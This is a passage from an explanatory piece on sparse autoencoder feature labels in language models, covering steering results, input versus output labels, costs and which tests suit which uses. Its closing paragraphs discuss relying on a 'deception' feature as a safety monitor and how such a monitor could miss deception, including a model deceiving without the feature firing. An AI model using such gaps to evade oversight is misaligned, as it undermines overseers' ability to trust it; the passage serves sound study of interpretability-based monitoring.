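The difference matters most in steering, where someone amplifies a feature to make a model write about a particular subject. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) describes a feature that activates strongly on the word "primary". Amplifying it had no useful effect at moderate strength, and at high strength the model only repeated "school". Amplifying another feature, associated with hair, led the model to write coherently about a girl's hair.

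Researchers scored each feature by how much amplifying it raised the probability of the tokens it was expected to promote, which requires only one run of the model. Features that scored well on this measure rarely scored well on a similar one for inputs. Early layers had more features tied to the input, and late layers had more that affected the output.

Arad and colleagues report that removing features with low output scores made steering two to three times as effective, but that figure comes from comparing their results with an earlier study's. In their own repeat of the experiment, choosing features by their effects helped less. The average steering score rose from 0.29 to 0.55 in one layer (1.9 times as high) and from 0.39 to 0.47 in another (1.2 times as high). Asking for the subject in the prompt scored about 1.07.

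### Connecting inputs to outputs

*From Input to Output* describes an agent that labels each feature's inputs, labels its effects and explains how the two are connected. Among 215 features whose input and effect labels both passed their tests, 70.7% had inputs and effects with different meanings. For example, one feature activated on "tourism" and promoted places such as Malibu, while another activated on "progress" and promoted British words such as "whilst".

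The input label can still be right despite a difference, because a language model predicts what comes next, and place names often follow a mention of tourism. But someone who amplified that feature expecting general talk about tourism would get a list of resorts.

The researchers found that only 7% of cases had no supported connection. The figure may be this low partly because it is easy to think of a connection between two ideas. To test this, a researcher could pair one feature's inputs with another's effects and count how often the judge still finds a connection.

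The agent used an average of 758,000 tokens per feature, about 157 times as many as the token change method. That is practical for a few important features, but a million features would take 758 billion tokens.

### Which tests are worth running

The right tests depend on what someone wants to do with the label:

| Use of the label | What to test | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Searching or sorting text | Whether the label predicts activation on that kind of text | Judging held-out examples |
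| Claiming that the network learned a concept | Entropy, then a comparison with random networks | Training new SAEs |
| Steering the model | The effect of amplifying the unit | One run of the model for a first check |
| Claiming that the model relies on the unit | Interchange interventions on several tasks | Designing tasks and running hundreds of prompt pairs |

Labels need the least evidence when they are used to search text. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes earlier work that used SAE features to suggest what makes people engage with news. One useful feature had the label "mentions being surprised or shocked". The claim is about news, and the language model is only a tool for sorting it, so even a feature from a random network would work if it picked out the right articles. The researcher still has to check the pattern on new articles.

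A claim that a model is safe needs much more evidence than a label that passes. Suppose a company argues that its model isn't deceiving anyone because a feature labeled "deception" stays inactive. The company first has to show that the feature rarely misses deception. Even if the feature activates on all 300 texts in a random sample of deceptive texts, it could still miss about 1% of such texts, because a feature with that miss rate would activate on all 300 about 5% of the time (0.99<sup>300</sup> ≈ 0.05). The result also applies only to the kinds of deception in the sample.

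The company then has to show that the model can't deceive without the feature. It could test this by holding the feature at zero during tasks on which the model is known to deceive. If the model still deceives, the feature's inactivity in normal use is no reason to trust the model.
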